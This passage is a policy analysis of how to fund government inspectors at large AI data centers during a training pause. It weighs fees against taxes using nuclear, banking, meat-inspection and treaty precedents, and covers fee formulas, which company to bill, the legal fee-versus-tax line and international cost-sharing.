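These percentages show that the industry could afford inspectors, but they are a poor guide to whether a government would fund them, because regulators have much smaller budgets than these companies. Full coverage of the 44 American sites would cost the equivalent of 40% of the NRC's 2026 budget of $971.5 million, and Congress would have to appropriate the money or make someone else pay. The percentages are also rough because the four companies don't own every site, and some of their capital spending is unrelated to AI.

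For operators, the larger cost would be interrupted work. If the computing hardware at a 100 MW site lasts five years and everything else lasts 15, the site depreciates by about $690 million a year, or $1.9 million a day. If inspections stopped the whole site for more than about four days a year, the lost time would cost the company more than the inspectors cost the agency. Scher and Thiergart also note that badly set limits on the network between chips could make running models less efficient. A company would probably accept a few more inspectors if that kept its chips running.

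## Whether developers should pay through fees

Two posts at each of the 99 listed sites would cost $585 million a year, which the companies that own the largest AI data centers could easily afford. Whether the government should bill them is a harder question, because the source of the money can affect how well the inspectors do their job. An agency funded by fees may go easy on the companies that pay them, while one funded by taxes may run short of money during a pause.

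### How existing programmes raise their money

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission must by law recover about 100% of its budget through fees on the nuclear industry, apart from some work that Congress has excluded, such as developing rules for new reactor designs. The exclusions came to $152.6 million of the $971.5 million budget for 2026, which left $818.8 million to collect after small billing adjustments.

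The agency first bills service fees, at $337 an hour for most work, which it expected to bring in $188.2 million. Annual fees cover the remaining $630.6 million. The annual fee for each of the 95 operating power reactors is $5.554 million, plus $325,000 towards regulating spent fuel and closed plants.

Because the annual fee covers whatever the service fees don't, it can rise when the agency does less work for individual companies. Expected service fees from power reactors fell from $174.1 million to $158.6 million in 2026, partly because staff now need fewer hours to review licence renewals. The budget for reactors rose at the same time, partly to pay for an office relocation, and the annual fee went up by 4.4%. If the Palisades plant in Michigan had not returned to the list of payers, each of the other 94 reactors would have owed about $59,000 more.

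Taxes pay for meat inspectors during a plant's regular shifts, up to eight hours a shift and five days a week, and the plant pays for overtime, weekends and holidays. If data centers were funded the same way, the companies' share would depend on how many shifts counted as regular. If the government paid for three shifts every weekday, companies would pay only for weekends, or about $167 million of the $585 million. If it paid for one shift each weekday, they would pay about $446 million.

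National banks pay their regulator, the OCC, a twice-yearly assessment based on their assets, at rates that fall as a bank grows. The OCC receives no money from Congress. Banks in poor condition pay a surcharge, which an AI regulator could copy by charging more to operators whose records repeatedly failed to match their chips.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the government of a country that holds chemical weapons pays to destroy them. It also pays for the international inspectors who verify the destruction, unless the treaty organisation's executive council decides otherwise.

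The closest precedent for AI is New York's RAISE Act, which regulates companies that train frontier models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, the state will charge large developers "in pro rata shares" for all direct and indirect costs of administering the law. A large developer is one with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. A large developer that doesn't pay its share may not develop or operate a frontier model in New York.

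Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ* puts New York's budget for carrying out its AI safety law at $10.4 million, so ten equal payers would owe about $1 million each. Two posts at every listed data center would cost 56 times as much. The clause on assessments doesn't specify what the shares are in proportion to, and the companies might dispute that for some time. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that earlier versions of the bill had no such assessment and that California's law has none.

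### The case for fees and the case for taxes

The argument for fees is that companies create the need for inspectors by building the data centers. A company that pays for inspection will also count it among the costs of building its next data center. If taxpayers pay instead, they subsidize the activity that the government is trying to restrain.

Fees can also grow with the industry. Full coverage of the large American sites would cost about $390 million a year now and $630 million a year at the end of 2028. If taxes funded the inspectors, Congress would have to find another $240 million a year within two years, whereas under fees the developers of new sites would pay the added cost.

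The argument for taxes is that everyone benefits from a pause that holds, including people in countries with no data centers. A nuclear operator gets a licence in return for its fees, and a meat packer gets a mark that lets it sell the meat. A company under a pause seems to be inconvenienced and get nothing in return. On this view, inspectors are more like police officers or soldiers, and the public should pay for them.

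An AI company would get something in return for inspection fees. It may be allowed to keep its chips running, which a government might forbid if it could not verify the pause. It also gets some assurance that its competitors are not training in secret. Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked for the whole industry to slow down together, and a company that wants this has a direct interest in having inspectors at its rivals' sites.

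A better objection to fees is that only declared sites can pay them. Some of the most important work in verifying a pause would be looking for undeclared data centers using satellite images, electricity records and chip sales. The agency would have to pay for this search with public money or by charging the companies that did declare their sites, which would penalize them for being honest.

Public money also has to come before fees. Starting a programme at the 44 large American sites would take about $470 million, most of it before the agency could bill for any inspection. Congress could treat this money as a loan, which would add about $2.1 million a year to the bill for each site if repaid over five years without interest.

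### Capture, budget shocks and pressure from payers

The Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw American savings banks, is the best evidence against funding inspectors through fees. It was funded by fees on the banks it supervised, and a bank could choose its regulator by changing its charter. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, switched to it from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency in 2007. Washington Mutual supplied between 12% and 15% of the office's revenue. A Senate investigation reported in 2011 that examiners had found more than 500 serious deficiencies at Washington Mutual over five years and that the office had failed to make the bank fix them. Washington Mutual collapsed in 2008, and Congress abolished the office soon afterwards.

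An AI inspectorate's income could be similarly concentrated. If it charged data centers by power, Colossus 2 alone would supply 8% of its revenue, and a company with several large campuses could supply a larger share than Washington Mutual supplied to its regulator. If there were only one AI regulator, a company could not switch to a friendlier one, but it could threaten to build its next site abroad.

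Tax-funded agencies defer to industry too. The Federal Aviation Administration does not charge American manufacturers for certifying their aircraft, yet it let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. Tax funding would not have made the OCC's examiners at JPMorgan and Wells Fargo less reliant on the banks' own reports or quicker to follow up complaints, so the agency's failures at those banks are not evidence against fees.

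The thrift office was probably vulnerable because it depended on a few big payers that were free to leave. A law could address both problems by putting every large site under one agency and making payment a condition of operating, as New York has done. The law should also keep companies from choosing or paying the individual inspectors. The pledges to host embedded evaluators are weaker on this point, since Anthropic will pay Accenture directly.

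The evidence suggests that fees protect an agency from budget shocks, but only if it can spend them without waiting for Congress. The automatic cuts of 2013 nearly closed the country's meat plants for lack of inspectors. During the 43-day government shutdown that began in October 2025, meat inspectors worked without pay, while the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency stayed open because it is funded by assessments on banks. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also charges fees but cannot spend them without an appropriation from Congress. It lost 510 employees in 16 months even though it recovers nearly all its costs from industry.

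Fee income can also fall. If a quarter of the 99 sites shut down during a pause, the agency would still have to check that nobody was using their chips, but it would have fewer sites to charge. The nuclear agency recalculates its fees every year and divides the total among those still paying. A data center programme would also benefit from a reserve. Six months of spending at $585 million a year is about $290 million, which the companies could pay in advance over the first few years.

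Companies that pay for inspection also press for it to be cheaper and quicker. In 1998 nuclear companies complained that inspectors were too intrusive, and a Senate subcommittee under Pete Domenici threatened to cut about 700 jobs at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Two years later the agency introduced its current, more limited inspection programme. It had other reasons for the change, including a wish to concentrate on the biggest risks, but its staff knew what had happened to the budget. Drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration since 1992, and in return the agency commits to deadlines for its reviews, which it renegotiates with them every five years.

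The newest example is a May 2025 executive order that told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to put fixed caps on the service fees for decisions that companies request. Nuclear News' *NRC asks for comments on FY 2026 fees proposal* (2026) lists the capped services, which include licences, construction permits and power increases but not inspections. Capping inspection bills would be much worse than capping licensing bills, because an operator could make its records slow to check and wait for the money to run out.

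Those who favour fees could reply that Congress or the President made most of these decisions, and that both can put the same pressure on an agency funded by taxes. That seems right, though fees do let payers argue that they are customers and deserve better value. For an inspectorate enforcing a pause, it would be better to fix the number of posts in law, so that the yearly argument over the size of the fee could not become an argument over how many people work at night.

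### Splitting $585 million

Suppose that Congress told the agency to recover the whole $585 million from the 99 sites. It could do this in three simple ways:

- **Flat fee.** Each site pays $585 million ÷ 99, or about $5.9 million.
- **Power.** The sites have 15,700 MW of IT power in total, so each megawatt costs about $37,000. Colossus 2, with 1,246 MW, pays about $46 million.
- **Hours used.** Each site pays $337 for every hour that an inspector is on duty there. Two posts cost $5.9 million, the same as the flat fee, but a site with more or fewer posts pays accordingly.

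The table compares the fees for four kinds of site, in millions of dollars a year. The last column shows a mixed fee, which spreads the $133 of the hourly rate that pays for the head office across all the sites by power and bills the other $204 by the hour.

| Site | Flat | By power | By hours | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, Dalton, 28 MW, two posts | 5.9 | 1.0 | 5.9 | 4.0 |
| Typical 100 MW site, two posts | 5.9 | 3.7 | 5.9 | 5.0 |
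| 100 MW site with its chips switched off, one post | 5.9 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Colossus 2, 1,246 MW, three posts | 5.9 | 46.4 | 8.9 | 23.7 |

The hours method still raises $585 million as long as there is one site with a single post for each campus with three.

A flat fee rewards consolidation, because a company saves $5.9 million a year whenever it merges two sites into one. Inspectors would also have one fewer gate to staff. But companies would have a reason to claim that two campuses a few kilometres apart were one site, so the definition of a site would need to be much tighter than Epoch's rule of thumb. Small operators would dislike a flat fee most, because it comes to about $185 per H100-equivalent at Dalton and $4 at Colossus 2. They could fairly complain that the rule protected their largest competitors.

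A fee based on power would cost every owner roughly 0.08% of what its site cost to build. The fee would encourage companies to buy chips that do more computing per watt, which they want to do anyway. Owners of less efficient chips would pay more for the same computing. Alibaba's site at Zhangbei would owe nearly $200 per H100-equivalent, about six times as much as Colossus 2, so China would probably prefer a charge per chip.

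The rate per megawatt would also have to fall over time. If it stayed at $37,000 while the 86 sites in Epoch's September data grew to 35 GW, it would raise $1.3 billion a year by the end of 2028, when round-the-clock coverage of the known sites above 100 MW would cost about $690 million.

A power charge should be based on a site's capacity, not on the electricity it uses. If a pause switched the data centers off, a charge on electricity use would raise almost nothing, but inspectors would still have to guard the chips.

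Hourly billing comes closest to matching what each site costs the agency. It encourages operators to make inspection easy, with one entrance, tidy records and few small training runs that need approval. It could also discourage honesty, because a company that reports a broken seal will pay for the investigation and might avoid the charge by keeping quiet. The sums are fairly small, though. Two inspectors working on a seal for a week would cost about $27,000, while a 100 MW site loses about $1.9 million in depreciation every day it stands idle. The law could waive the fee for investigations that begin with an operator's own report.

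Hourly billing might affect the agency more than the companies. Inspectors who bring in money by the hour have no reason to finish early, and a manager short of funds might prefer a site that accepts long bills to one that disputes them. The mixed method reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. It seems the best of the four, mainly because only the largest campuses would be charged far more or less than their inspections cost, and their owners can most easily afford it.

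### Which company should get the bill

At many sites the building, the chips and the AI models belong to different companies. At Stargate Abilene in Texas, for example, Crusoe built the data center, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. The agency could bill any of the three.

The building operator is the easiest to find, because it appears in land records and on the air-quality permit. It controls the gate and the power supply. But it may be a landlord that does not know what its tenants compute, and it may earn much less per megawatt than they do.

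Developers are arguably the most responsible for the problem, since a pause is about training models, and New York bills them for that reason. Billing them is difficult because a developer can rent chips from several cloud companies and switch from month to month, while a cloud company may have thousands of customers on one site. A developer that broke the pause through a shell company would not be on the list of payers.

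Who pays would also depend on how the law defines a developer. New York's revenue test leaves out a company that spends heavily on models before it has many customers. PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* describes a proposed successor law that would cover any developer that had spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years. That test better identifies who could train a dangerous model, but the agency would have to audit the spending.

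The chip owner is probably the right company to bill for the posts. It stays the same for years, the inspectors need its declaration of chips anyway, and it can pass the cost on to its customers through the rental price. At 1,050 H100-equivalents per megawatt, $5.9 million a year at a 100 MW site is $56 per chip, or less than one cent for each hour of the year, which customers would hardly notice.

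Developers could pay separately for work that they alone cause. For example, the draft treaty requires two inspectors to review each small training run, which would cost about $5,400 if each spent a working day on it. A fee of that size is too small to stop useful research, but it would give a company with a thousand such runs a year a reason to combine some of them.

If the chip owner did not pay, the agency would need someone else it could collect from. Making building operators liable for unpaid fees would give them a reason to check their tenants, and it would help when the chip owner is foreign, as Core42 is at Lake Mariner.

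### The legal line between a fee and a tax

Federal agencies can already charge for some of their work without a new law. The Independent Offices Appropriation Act of 1952, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes it, lets agencies recover the cost of services to "identifiable recipients". The Supreme Court set limits on these fees in National Cable Television Association v. United States (1974).

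The Federal Communications Commission had been charging cable companies 30 cents a year per subscriber to recover the cost of regulating them. The Court held that under the 1952 law an agency could charge a company only for the value of what the company received, and could not make the industry pay for the benefit to the public. Justice William O. Douglas explained that a fee is tied to a voluntary act, such as applying for a licence to practise medicine or run a broadcasting station. A charge on a whole industry for the general cost of regulating it is more like a tax, and taxing is a job for Congress. In a companion case decided the same day, the Court rejected yearly assessments on electricity and gas companies for similar reasons.

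A fee for inspection hours at a data center might pass that test if the company needed a licence to operate, because a federal appeals court has allowed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to charge its licensees for inspections. If the pause simply banned training, it would be hard to argue that a company had asked for inspectors. A charge based on power would almost certainly fail without a new law. Under that charge, Colossus 2 would pay $46 million for three inspector posts that cost $8.9 million.

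Congress can solve this by authorising the charge itself. In Skinner v. Mid-America Pipeline Co. (1989), a pipeline company argued that the user fees funding the government's pipeline safety programme were really taxes, and that Congress had delegated its taxing power too loosely. The Court ruled unanimously that the label didn't matter, because Congress may delegate its taxing power, like its other powers, as long as it gives the agency adequate guidance.

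The pipeline law is one example of adequate guidance. It specified which companies had to pay and what the money was for. It required the Transportation Department to base the fees on the volume, mileage or revenue of the pipelines, and it limited the total to 105% of what Congress had appropriated for the programme. In 2025 the Court relied on the same reasoning in FCC v. Consumers' Research to uphold a levy on telephone companies that pays for service in poor and rural areas, though that levy has no fixed dollar ceiling.

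A law for data centers could follow the pipeline model closely. It would name chip owners above a certain size, list the costs they must cover, base the fees on either power or chips, and cap total fees slightly above the programme's budget. Such a law would carry little legal risk. The greater risk is that an agency under pressure to start quickly would rely on the 1952 law alone, lose in court, and have to refund its first year of fees.

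### What the industry has agreed to pay

No AI company is known to have taken a position on paying for government inspectors in its data centers. According to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for the RAISE Act, but their comments were about having similar rules in two large states and did not mention the assessment. Both are among the companies that must register with New York by 1 January, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

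The best evidence of how companies would react to inspection fees comes from a dispute over electricity. In March seven companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI) signed the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). They promised to pay the full cost of the power plants that supply their data centers and of the upgrades needed to deliver the electricity, "whether they use the electricity or not". They therefore accepted a charge for capacity that someone must keep ready, and night inspectors at a quiet site are a similar cost.

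The pledge is voluntary, and Colman, Miller and Long (2026) reported in *Trump and AI leaders tout his ‘build your own power plant’ pledge* that energy market experts did not expect it to protect households. According to NPR, the independent monitor of PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states and Washington, D.C., estimates that data centers have cost PJM's customers about $29 billion over roughly two years. Two years of the inspection programme would cost about 4% of that.

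Companies were more careful in their answers to three Democratic senators than in the pledge. *Warren, Senators Secure New Commitments from Big Tech on Electricity Costs* (2026), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, quotes Google as committed to paying for all the electricity it uses and "contributing to other costs associated with growth". Microsoft, CoreWeave and Equinix supported separate electricity rates for data centers, which Google had called discriminatory in 2024. The companies would not disclose the rates in their contracts.

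By October, none of the seven companies in the senators' inquiry had agreed that a company should pay for plants and power lines built only because of its own sites, according to UA.News. The companies were Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, CoreWeave, Digital Realty and Equinix, four of which had signed the pledge in March. They were willing to pay the direct costs of serving their sites but, as Tom's Hardware also reports, objected to paying for power plants and transmission lines that could also serve other customers. The senators who wrote the report are critics of the industry, and the companies might describe their answers differently.

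One example in the inquiry is the utility Entergy's plan to buy a power plant in Louisiana. Analysts think Meta's planned 4,500 MW data center is the main reason for the purchase, which could add $8 to $13 to an average customer's monthly bill. Meta denies that its project is responsible.

If companies took the same view of inspection, they would accept paying for the inspectors at their own sites but oppose paying for anything else. No company would then willingly fund the agency's head office, the search for undeclared sites or the development of monitoring devices. An hourly rate partly hides these shared costs because it includes the head office. A separate annual fee, which provides 77% of the nuclear agency's fee income, would make them visible, and lobbyists would presumably oppose that fee first.

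Congress is moving slowly towards making large electricity users pay. In September the House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act by 417 votes to 3, but the bill only tells states to consider making data centers above 100 MW pay their full additional costs (Financial Express, 2026). It then failed a procedural vote in the Senate. In November the Senate passed a broader bill by 62 votes to 33, according to TechRadar's *US AI data centers over 20MW could now cover more grid costs* (2026). That bill would have federal energy regulators set financial protections covering data centers that need more than 20 MW, but the House has yet to act on it.

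If that bill became law, regulators would presumably need to know which data centers exceed 20 MW. An inspectorate could use a list of those sites to start its own billing register, and the list would include sites much smaller than the 100 MW ones that dominate Epoch's data.

### Paying for an international inspectorate

An international agency could not easily bill American companies directly, because Congress would have to authorize a foreign body to collect the money. It would be simpler for governments to pay the agency and each decide whether to recover the cost from their own companies. The governments would still have to agree on how to split the cost, and the obvious formulas give very different results.

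Full coverage of the 48 known running sites with at least 100 MW would cost about $420 million a year. Under the rule for chemical weapons, the country with the sites would pay, so the United States would owe about $386 million for its 44 sites and China about $24 million for its three.

IAEA members fund most of its safeguards through contributions roughly proportional to the size of their economies. Under the similar United Nations scale for 2025 to 2027, the United States pays 22% and China 20%. At those rates, the United States would owe about $92 million, China about $84 million, and the rest of the world about $240 million. China would pay more than three times the cost of inspecting its own sites. Countries without data centers would pay more than half of the total and might well question the arrangement.

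A third possibility is the arrangement at Votkinsk and Magna, where each side paid for its own inspectors. Keeping one Chinese inspector on duty at all hours at each of the 44 American sites would cost about $130 million a year at the nuclear agency's rate, though perhaps much less at Chinese salaries. American inspectors at the three Chinese sites would cost $9 million. Under this arrangement, neither government could weaken the inspection of its own sites by withholding money. The country with fewer data centers would pay more for inspectors, while the other would pay for most of the escorts.

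In 2002 GAO found that the OPCW, which inspects chemical weapons, had budget problems partly because countries were slow to reimburse it for inspecting their weapons, and that it had cut back its inspections as a result. The IAEA's problem was instead that its members held its budget to almost no real growth from the mid-1980s until 2003, although the amount of nuclear material it had to check kept increasing.

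A treaty for data centers could avoid the first problem by requiring payment a year in advance and treating a missed payment as a violation. It could avoid the second by tying each country's contribution to its declared computing capacity, so that the budget grew whenever a country added chips. The United States would then be the largest payer by a wide margin, and Congress could recover the money from chip owners. But this formula would give every government a small reason to declare fewer chips, so the treaty should also guarantee the agency a minimum budget that does not depend on the declarations.
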